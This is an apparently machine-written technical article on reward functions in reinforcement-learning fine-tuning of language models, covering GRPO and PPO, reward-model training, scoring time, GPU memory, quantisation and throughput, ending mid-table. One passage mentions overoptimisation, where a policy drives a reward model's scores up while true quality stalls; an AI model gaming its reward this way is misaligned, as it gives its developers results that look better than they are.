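# Reward-model size, scoring time and GPU memory in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

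## What a reward function does in a training step

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage of training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes preference fine-tuning, in which the score approximates human preferences, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

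In both uses, the scorer is the reward function. It can be a language model larger than the one in training or ten lines of Python. Training needs a score for every answer, and a large scorer takes up GPU memory that the model in training also needs, so a scorer that needs less compute and memory can save a lot of time and hardware. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how good the trained model is.

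### From prompts to an update

The language model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it generates during training is a rollout. In each step, the policy generates several rollouts for every prompt in a batch, and the reward function scores each rollout. The training program then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected, and the optimiser uses them to update the policy. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

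The training runs in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 16 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each, so the reward function had to score 128 answers before each update. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) lists 64 rollouts per step, also with 8 per prompt.

The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens (words and word-pieces) in a rollout if its advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The reward function usually scores only the finished answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call this an outcome-level reward and distinguish it from step-level rewards, which score each stage of a chain of reasoning.

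Two restraints limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the gain from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20% in either direction. The other restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

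### PPO, GRPO and the models in memory

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) computes advantages using a second trained network, the critic, which predicts at each token how much reward the answer will earn. The advantage is roughly the amount by which the result exceeds the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and described two problems with the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token.

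GRPO drops the critic and uses the average score of the rollouts for the same prompt as its baseline. The reward function still scores every rollout, and it must score several per prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*) before the average can be computed. DeepSeek later used GRPO on a much larger model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

Memory use depends on which models are being trained. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), who describe a system for this kind of training in *HybridFlow*, point out that a model in training needs memory for its parameters, gradients and optimiser state, while a model that only reads and scores text needs memory for its parameters.

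| Model | Job in the step | Held in GPU memory | Typical PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates rollouts and learns | Parameters, gradients, optimiser states | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts reward at each token | Parameters, gradients, optimiser states | Yes | No |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | Parameters | Yes | Only with a KL penalty |
| Reward model | Scores rollouts | Parameters | Yes | Only if the scorer is a neural network |

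The reward model can still be one of the largest models used in a training step. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each.

Replacing a learned reward model with a fixed rule can also remove the need for a reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the KL penalty helps keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, while a rule that compares final answers isn't limited to a particular kind of text. The paper's experiments therefore omit the penalty, which saves the memory and computation of the reference model. With a rule and no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy out of the four models.

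### A group of four

For each rollout, GRPO subtracts the mean score of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, to one prompt. The table shows what five different reward functions would lead to.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
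|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.22 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 104, 102, 101, 101 | 102 | 1.22 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first three reward functions produce the same update, although one scores everything a hundred points higher and another uses a tenth of the range, because only the relative spacing of scores within the group matters. Under GRPO, a small scorer can therefore replace a large one without changing the update if it spaces the answers to each prompt the same way, even if the two differ widely on which prompts got good answers overall. With the pass-or-fail scorer in the fourth row, the update still favors A but pushes B down along with C and D.

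In the last row there is nothing to compare, so the prompt contributes no update and the work of generating and scoring its answers is wasted. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens with right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44%.

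One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups whose rewards are all identical and keep sampling until the batch is full. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study of models that assess image quality, 15.75% of GRPO groups were of this kind. Resampling eliminated them and improved the results somewhat, but it lengthened an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 0.81 to 1.13 hours, and the final system went back to plain GRPO. A scalar reward model largely avoids the problem because it almost never gives eight identical scores. But dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges even small differences between scores, including noise.

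*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticizes that division for another reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The paper proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a group split 7–1 is amplified the most. This is true of the single odd answer, whose advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split. It is less true of the whole update, because by Bay and Yearick's formula an even split still has the larger multiplier, 0.5 compared with 0.33. The choice between the two methods may make little difference at small scale. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. Without the division, though, the size of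 the updates again depends on the scale of the scores, and the third scorer in the table would produce updates a tenth as large as the first scorer's.

### Kinds of reward function

A scalar reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt and the answer once and outputs a single number. Developers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs this number. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is one example.

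A generative judge is a language model that writes out its assessment, often with reasoning, before the training program reads a score from the text. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a setup at Tencent, where a pattern-matching rule extracts the score. The judge has to generate its text token by token, as the policy does, whereas a scalar reward model needs only one forward pass.

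For a narrow task, such as checking whether a summary contradicts its source, a small model trained only for that task may be enough to score outputs. The scorer can be as small as a probe, a classifier that takes the internal activations of a frozen language model as input.

Some reward functions are not learned. A rule-based check compares the output with a known solution or a stated requirement. In the mathematics experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a response scored 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An execution-based reward comes from running the output. For example, a training program can run a generated function against unit tests and give a reward of 1 if they all pass.

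*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) counts mathematics checks and unit tests as proxies, along with learned reward models. Mathematics checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, and no set of unit tests covers every case.

### Training a scalar reward model from preferences

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a number. The usual training data for a scalar reward model are therefore pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, either by people or by an automatic method. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, connects such choices to scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it in its standard form, where r is the score:

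probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 = e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If both answers score the same, the model assigns the chosen one a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the optimiser strongly pushes its score up relative to the other answer's.

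The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another. The offset also has no effect in GRPO, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO is well suited to reward models trained this way.

### Accurate scorers and good policies

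The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Measuring accuracy takes little compute because it involves no reinforcement learning. But developers ultimately want a good policy, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between reward-model accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

Malik and colleagues scored reward models on their benchmark, where the task is to find the one correct answer among four. They first used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 ready-made answers, with no training involved. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The team then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores went with weaker policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Some of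 the highest-scoring reward models led to weak policies, mainly when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had found much the same pattern. Accuracy and policy quality were positively related, but the link was weaker for PPO than for picking the best answer, and policies differed considerably even when their reward models were about equally accurate.

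This is partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever the scores of the policy's likely answers are close together, even if their order is correct. They tested this by comparing ordinary reward models with one built to rank every pair correctly but with little separation between scores. They measured true quality by the score of another reward model, as is common in such experiments. It rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with one that ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Over longer training, the imperfect models ran into overoptimisation, in which a reward model's scores can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

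It is less clear how far this carries over to GRPO. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels out any uniform shrinking of the scores, as in the third row of the table above. Such shrinking should therefore slow training less under GRPO.

Which pairs a reward model gets wrong also matters. Shang and colleagues show that an error on an answer the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors likely to be harmless. A benchmark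 score is therefore a reasonable basis for rejecting a bad reward model, but it is weak evidence that a larger one is worth using. Training the same policy with each candidate and testing the results is a better comparison.

### Three costs

Scoring time, peak GPU memory and step time are weighed against the quality of the policy. Scoring time is the time the reward function takes to score one rollout or one batch, and the two can differ greatly because a scorer may handle many rollouts at once. Peak GPU memory is the most memory in use at any moment of the step. It can be less than the memory of all the models combined, since models that share GPUs can take turns, though they must then be moved in and out. Step time is the wall-clock time of one full cycle of generating, scoring and updating. Scoring time adds to step time in full only when the other work has to wait for the scores.

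## The time and memory one score takes

The time and memory a score takes depend mainly on the reward model's size and on whether it only processes the rollout or also has to generate text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, therefore count 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

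### A scalar reward model

A scalar reward model with N parameters performs about 2NL operations to score a rollout of L tokens, prompt included. For 8 billion parameters and 2,000 tokens, that is 32 trillion operations. Dividing by the GPU's speed gives the scoring time, but no GPU sustains its advertised peak, so *SLIM* (2026), a method for predicting how fast language models run, multiplies the peak by a calibrated efficiency factor. Pope and colleagues reached 76% of peak with a 540-billion-parameter model reading large batches of text on 64 of Google's AI chips.

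The 2NL rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which grow with the square of the number of tokens, L. *SLIM* counts them as 4L²D operations per layer, where D is the size of the vector that represents each token. For a model with 32 layers and a D of 4,096, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, this adds about 7% to the rule's estimate at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 20,000. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens, which these models don't use, roughly halves both figures. The rule is accurate enough for chat answers but underestimates the computation for very long chains of reasoning.

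At 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights take 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 140 GB for one with 70 billion. Measured use is a little higher. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a peak of 148.2 GB for Llama-3.1-70B.

Part of the excess is activations, the model's intermediate results. These stay small in a model that only scores, because it can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. The widest layers in Llama 3.1 8B produce 14,336 numbers per token, so the output of one such layer for 16 rollouts of 2,000 tokens takes about 0.9 GB.

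A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N is the total parameter count in the memory formula but only the number used per token in the operation formula. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. In the Finnish study it took 61.8 GB of memory, as its full size implies, but it needs only about as many operations as a 3-billion-parameter model.

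### A judge that also writes

A generative judge processes the same L tokens, plus its instructions, and then generates M tokens of assessment. This raises the operation count to 2N(L + M). Generating 500 tokens after a 2,000-token rollout increases the arithmetic by 25%, but can increase the time by far more.

Computing speed limits how fast a model reads, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which the GPU can fetch data from its memory) limits how fast it writes. When a model reads, all the tokens are available at once, so the GPU uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens, and the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to go through all the weights again for every token. If the GPU produces one judgement at a time, it fetches 16 GB per token and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. imec's *What is your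 GPU waiting for?* explains the difference by the number of operations performed per byte fetched, which is high in reading and low in writing.

Batching helps because one fetch of the weights can serve every judgement in the batch. The cost formulas in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) accordingly divide the weight traffic by the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, takes the time for one writing step to be the longer of two times:

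time per step = max(bytes of weights / memory bandwidth, 2N × batch size / operations per second)

Adding judgements to a batch doesn't slow the step until computing takes as long as fetching the model's weights. *Inference Arithmetic*, a worked guide to these calculations, puts this point at 295 tokens for a model of 69 billion parameters on hardware that performs 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations and fetches 6.7 TB per second. In its example, reading a 1,024-token prompt takes 36.6 milliseconds and writing one token takes 12.75, so the hardware could read about 350 tokens in the time it takes to write one.

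Erdil's formula assumes short texts. For longer ones, the key-value cache also matters. It stores the vectors that attention needs from every earlier token, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.1 8B it takes about 131 kB per token, or 0.33 GB for a rollout and judgement totalling 2,500 tokens. The judgements in a batch share the weights, but each needs its own cache, so a larger batch has more cache to store and fetch at each step. Pope and colleagues calculate that a model with more than 500 billion parameters needs a 3 TB cache, three times the size of its weights, for a batch of 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each. Newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among several attention heads.

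### An example with 1,024 rollouts

Suppose a training step produces 1,024 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each. Assume a GPU with 80 GB of memory, a peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, close to Nvidia's figures for the H100. If it sustains 40% of its peak computing speed and 75% of its bandwidth, it performs 400 trillion operations and moves 2.5 TB per second. The times below exclude attention comparisons and the processing of the judge's instructions.

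| Scorer | Weights | Largest cache | Reading | Writing | Total GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 16 GB | None needed | 82 s | None | 82 s |
| 70B scalar model | 140 GB | None needed | 717 s | None | 717 s |
| 8B judge, 500 tokens, 128 at a time | 16 GB | 42 GB | 82 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 8B judge, 500 tokens, one at a time | 16 GB | 0.3 GB | 82 s | 3,337 s | 3,419 s |
| 8B judge, 5,000 tokens, 64 at a time | 16 GB | 59 GB | 82 s | 1,720 s | 1,802 s |

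Each reading time is 2NL multiplied by 1,024 and divided by 400 trillion. The 70B model doesn't fit on one GPU. Split across two, its 717 seconds of work would take about six minutes if moving data between them took no time. On eight GPUs, the 8B scalar model would finish in 10 seconds, the 70B model in 90 and the first judge in 21.

For the first judge, the 1,024 rollouts make eight batches of 128, and each batch takes 500 writing steps. Each step fetches 16 GB of weights and an average of 38 GB of cache, which takes 21.5 milliseconds, so all 4,000 steps take 86 seconds. Writing 500 tokens takes about as long as reading 2,000, so the judge uses about twice as much GPU time as a scalar model of the same size. It still uses only about a quarter as much as the 70B scalar model.

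That advantage disappears if the judge reasons at length. Writing ten times as many tokens takes twenty times as long, because the longer texts need so much cache that only half as many fit in a batch. The judge then takes two and a half times as long as the 70B scalar model, so the length of a judge's output can affect scoring time more than its parameter count does.

Some judges also assess the same answer repeatedly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, had a 27-billion-parameter judge write up to 32 assessments and added up the scores. They report that this could improve judgements more than using a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters. The 8B judge in the example would take 46 minutes to write 32 assessments of every rollout at 500 tokens each. Liu and colleagues' judge can score several answers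 in one assessment, so a group of answers can share the writing time. Running a scalar model again is usually pointless because it returns the same score each time.

### Measured times for scalar models and judges

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, timed a range of reward models on the same four test sets, using two older Nvidia GPUs (V100s with 32 GB of memory each). Three of the sets are public benchmarks. The fourth, xf-edu-preference, has 1,000 pairs of answers from educational applications, and teachers chose between the answers in each pair. The table gives wall-clock seconds for the full sets and the average accuracy.

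| Model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | xf-edu-preference | Total | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 419 | 114 | 435 | 658 | 1,626 | 57.3% |
| Skywork-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 426 | 158 | 443 | 779 | 1,806 | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 1,401 | 2,403 | 9,364 | 2,110 | 15,277 | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with AutoRubric | Judge with a fixed list of criteria | 2,853 | 3,061 | 33,792 | 1,528 | 41,233 | 55.8% |
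| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Judge that reasons at length | Not given | 46,308 | 101,521 | 2,122 | Not given | Not given |

Qwen3-8B took 8.5 times as long as Skywork-8B overall, much more than the factor of two in the worked example. The ratio varied from 2.7 on the educational pairs to 21 on RM-Bench. It was so high on RM-Bench partly because the benchmark has 1,327 prompts with six answers each, which make 11,943 comparisons. A scalar model can score each of the 7,962 answers once and compare the scores, whereas a judge that compares two answers at a time has to write a verdict for every comparison. In GRPO, a judge that compared every pair of rollouts for a prompt would likewise need 28 verdicts for a group of eight, while one that scored each rollout separately would need only eight.

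The reasoning judge's scoring time depends heavily on the length of the text. It took 75 seconds per pair on JudgeBench, which contains hard problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and 2 seconds per pair on the educational set. On JudgeBench it took 293 times as long as Skywork-8B. A training team that estimates a judge's scoring time from easy prompts could badly underestimate the time needed for hard ones.

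The slower models were not reliably more accurate. Skywork-8B was more accurate on average than the Qwen3-8B judge, but on RM-Bench it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for that judge and 72.4% for the reasoning judge. As the previous section explained, a reward model's accuracy is weak evidence about the policy it will train, so these figures support the timing comparison more than any ranking by quality.

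Scoring time also fell by less than the 2NL rule predicts when the model got smaller. Wang and colleagues' own scorer, which attaches probes to a frozen model, took 1,997 seconds with 8 billion parameters and 1,351 with 4 billion. Halving the size cut the time by only about a third, presumably because preparing the text and starting each batch take nearly as long for a small model as for a large one.

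### Software and batching

A small scorer therefore needs efficient software to be as fast as its size suggests. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (July 2026), Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy compared several ways of running a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, which is much smaller than the models above. DeBERTa-v3-large is an encoder, a kind of transformer that reads text in both directions and can't generate text. They tested on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3060 GPU and 6 GB of GPU memory.

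Plain PyTorch runs a model one operation at a time from a Python program. ONNX Runtime runs a fixed graph of the whole computation, and PyTorch's torch.compile option merges operations into faster ones. Pulipaka and colleagues scored 60 answers one by one in each of several separate launches and averaged the results across launches.

| Software | Median on GPU | 95th percentile on GPU | Median on CPU |
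|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 57.2 ms | 148.2 ms | 602.4 ms |
| ONNX Runtime, called from C++ | 27.4 ms | 116.2 ms | 335.9 ms |
| torch.compile | 19.0 ms | 25.6 ms | 628.8 ms |

The same model on the same GPU ran three times as fast with torch.compile as in plain PyTorch. But torch.compile has to recompile when an input has a new shape, and the tests didn't include a text long enough to cause that delay midway. On the CPU, torch.compile gave no benefit, and ONNX Runtime was the fastest. Calling ONNX Runtime from Python took about 349 ms on the CPU, nearly the same as from C++, so a team would not have to rewrite its scorer in another language.

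Batching made a larger difference. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block, so the program pads shorter answers with meaningless tokens. Without batching, the C++ engine scored 39.8 answers per second on the GPU. With unsorted batches of two to eight, it scored only 10.0 to 11.1 per second, which is 3.5 to 4 times slower. Sorting the answers so that each batch held similar lengths raised throughput to between 51.5 and 53.7. At those speeds, 1,024 answers would take 102 seconds in unsorted batches of eight, 26 seconds one by one and 19 seconds in sorted batches. On the CPU, sorting prevented the slowdown, but batches were never faster than single answers.

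Throughput probably fell this much because of how the program padded answers. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the unsorted method in one place as padding to the longest answer in the batch and in another as padding to a fixed length. Padding two answers to the length of the longer one can at most double the work, yet throughput at a batch size of two fell by a factor of 3.6. A fixed length well above the average of 221 tokens would explain the larger drop. Software that pads only to the longest answer in each batch should lose less throughput, though sorting would still help.

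Running two copies of the scorer on the GPU at once was about 19 times slower than sending two requests to one copy, and five or more copies ran out of memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested two encoder models on one laptop at 32-bit precision and ran no reinforcement learning. Better software would probably gain less with an 8B model on a data-centre GPU, because more of the running time goes to large matrix multiplications, which plain PyTorch already handles well. Some measurements were also noisy. When the team repeated one CPU test of the second model in plain PyTorch, the median fell from 1,351 ms to 468 ms.

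### Frozen models and models in training

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) say in *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* that a model in training typically needs eight times the memory of a frozen one, such as the reward model. In the usual training recipe, the GPU holds 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only the 2-byte value, which explains the factor of eight. Training also stores activations from every layer until the gradients are ready.

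An 8B policy in training thus takes about 128 GB, not counting activations, and a frozen 8B reward model takes 16 GB. PPO with four models of this size takes 288 GB, of which the reward model accounts for 6%. GRPO without a reference model takes 144 GB, of which the reward model accounts for 11%. Removing a reward model as large as the policy therefore saves less memory than removing the critic. A 70B reward model, however, takes 140 GB, which is more than the 8B policy needs for its parameters, gradients and optimiser state.

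### Quantised weights

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut the memory for weights by 75%. In the Finnish study, peak memory for Llama-3.1-70B fell by only 64%, from 148.2 GB to 53.6 GB, because quantisation usually leaves the activations and some parts of the model at higher precision. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%. With 8-bit weights it fell further, to 65.1%, so the quantisation method matters as well as the number of bits.

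Quantising a scalar model saves memory but not necessarily time, because the model still performs the same 2NL operations and must also convert its weights back before using them. A quantised judge writes somewhat faster because it fetches fewer bytes. For the first judge in the worked example, 4-bit weights would cut the data fetched per step from 54 GB to 42 GB and the writing time from 86 to 67 seconds. Most of the remaining time is spent fetching the cache, which stays at 16 bits.

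Small changes in a reward model's scores can reverse its preferences without affecting its average accuracy. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantised six reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and counted how many of 2,985 choices on the RewardBench benchmark changed. These are the results for NF4, a common 4-bit format:

| Base model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Choices changed |
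|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.5% | 85.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.1% | 91.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9% | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 1.2% |

Quantisation changed 119 of the 1B model's choices, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy barely changed. Shewale and colleagues explain the pattern by treating quantisation as random noise in the difference between two scores. If the original difference is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of a reversal is about Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of σ gives a 16% chance, and one of 2σ gives about 2%. Small models' choices reverse more often because more of their score differences are small compared with the noise. The formula overestimated the total number of reversals for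 every scalar model tested and greatly underestimated it for some generative judges.

The effect was greater when the scorer picked the best of many answers. Given 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, the two versions of the 1B model chose different ones for half the problems, partly because of ties. The final numbers in the chosen answers differed on only 4.5% of problems, since many of the 64 solutions reached the same number. In a test with wrong solutions written to be persuasive, a cruder 4-bit method increased the 0.6B model's errors from 5.9% to 10.5% of problems but did not affect the 8B model.

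Shewale and colleagues did not train any policies with the quantised models. Under GRPO, the noise should matter most in groups with nearly equal scores, where dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. Still, when memory is the main limit, quantising a larger model looks better than using a smaller one at full precision. The 4B model at 4 bits should need less than 3 GB for its weights and was 94.5% accurate, while the 1.7B model at 16 bits needs 3.4 GB and was 92.1% accurate. However, the 4B model needs more than twice as many operations per score.

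### Adapters on a shared backbone

The policy, reference model, critic and reward model often start from the same base model, so storing each in full wastes memory on nearly identical weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model and trains small extra matrices, called adapters. Several models can then share one copy of the base model and differ only in their adapters and output layers.

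Santacroce, Lu and colleagues built such a system for PPO, called Hydra-PPO, in *Efficient RLHF* (2023). They first trained one model with two output layers, one to predict the next token and one to give a reward. They then added one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. Switching both adapters off restores the original model, which serves as both the reference model and the reward model.

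With Llama 7B, the models took 15.9 GB per GPU, compared with 53.2 GB for ordinary PPO with LoRA. Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory to raise the batch size from 1 to 4. Total use stayed at around 70 GB, and the time per training sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. That time includes generation and updates, so it doesn't measure scoring alone. The reward model still has to run a full pass over every rollout.

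With GPT-4 as judge, Hydra-PPO had a higher average win rate than ordinary LoRA-PPO with Llama 7B (55.5% against 50.7%) but a lower one with OPT-1.3B (52.3% against 56.6%). Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model has too little capacity to serve as both language model and reward model. Using a single adapter for the policy and the critic saved slightly more memory but lowered the average win rate with Llama 7B to 46.5%.

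Sharing a backbone also means the reward model must have the same base model and size as the policy, so a team can't pair a 7B policy with a 70B reward model or a very small one. The common base may help, since Malik and colleagues found weaker policies mainly where the policy and reward model had different origins. GRPO has no critic, so sharing a backbone removes less duplication there.

### Offloading layers

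If a reward model is too large for the GPU, its weights can stay in the computer's main memory while software copies each layer to the GPU when it is needed. This does not change the weights or the scores, but the connection between main memory and the GPU is much slower than the GPU's own memory. At an assumed 50 GB per second, copying the 140 GB of weights in a 70B model takes 2.8 seconds.

For a scalar model, copying can add almost no delay, because the GPU can compute one layer while the next is arriving. The batch of 64 rollouts in the worked example takes 45 seconds to compute. Computation takes longer than copying once a batch contains about 8,000 tokens, or four rollouts of 2,000. This threshold doesn't depend on model size, because computation and copying both grow in proportion to N. By this calculation, a single 80 GB GPU could run the 70B scalar model at close to its normal speed,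 though real systems would lose some time to imperfect overlap and other traffic on the connection.

The same method is very slow for a judge because it needs all its weights again for every token it generates. Copying the 8B judge's 16 GB of weights takes 0.32 seconds, compared with 21.5 milliseconds for a normal generation step. Over the 4,000 steps in the example, generation would take 21 minutes instead of 86 seconds.

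## How scoring affects training throughput

The gain from faster scoring depends on how much of each step the training program spends waiting for scores. Halving the scoring time doesn't halve the training time, because each step also includes generating rollouts and updating the policy.

### The gain from a faster scorer

Let f be scoring's share of the step time, and let the whole step take 1 unit of time. Scoring takes f and everything else takes 1 − f. A scorer that is k times faster takes f/k, so the new step takes 1 − f + f/k, and

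speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), which even a scorer that took no time could not exceed. The speed-up formula is known as Amdahl's law, and it applies to speeding up any one part of a process.

In *RollPacker*, a paper on a faster training system, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how long each part of a training step takes. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, with 128 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and up to 16,000 tokens per rollout. They scored mathematics answers with fixed rules, coding answers by running the code, and a third set of tasks with a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The last three columns apply the formula to their measurements.

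| Task | Generating | Scoring | Updating | Scorer 2 times faster | Scorer 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% | 1.07× | 1.13× | 1.15× |
| 7B judge | 71% | 7% | 22% | 1.04× | 1.07× | 1.08× |

In a ten-day training run, instant scoring would save 12 hours on mathematics, 17 hours with the judge and 31 hours on code. The gains are much larger when scoring takes up most of the step. If it took up 80%, a scorer twice as fast would make training 1.67 times as fast, one ten times as fast would make it 3.57 times as fast, and instant scoring would make it 5 times as fast.

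The formula also covers slower scorers, for which k is below 1. If a team replaced the 7B judge with one that took ten times as long to score, the whole step would take 0.93 + 0.70 = 1.63 times as long. When scoring is a small part of the step, a smaller scorer saves little time, but a much larger one can still make the step much longer.

A faster scorer can lengthen training if the policy then needs more steps to reach the same quality. Replacing the 7B judge with an instant scorer would make each step 1.08 times as fast, so the time saved would disappear if the policy needed 8% more steps. If scoring took 80% of step time, an instant scorer would save time unless the policy needed at least five times as many steps.

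### What changes scoring's share

When all the GPUs take part in scoring and share the work evenly,

scoring time = rollouts × calls per rollout × GPU time per call / number of GPUs

The example in the previous section had 1,024 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each. Suppose that eight GPUs generate them in 200 seconds, score them, and then update the policy in 60 seconds. With the 8B judge that writes 500 tokens, scoring takes 21 seconds, or 7% of the step, the same share as in the RollPacker measurement. Other scorers give very different shares:

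| Scorer | Scoring time | Share of step | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 10 s | 4% | 1.04× |
| 8B judge, 500 tokens | 21 s | 7% | 1.08× |
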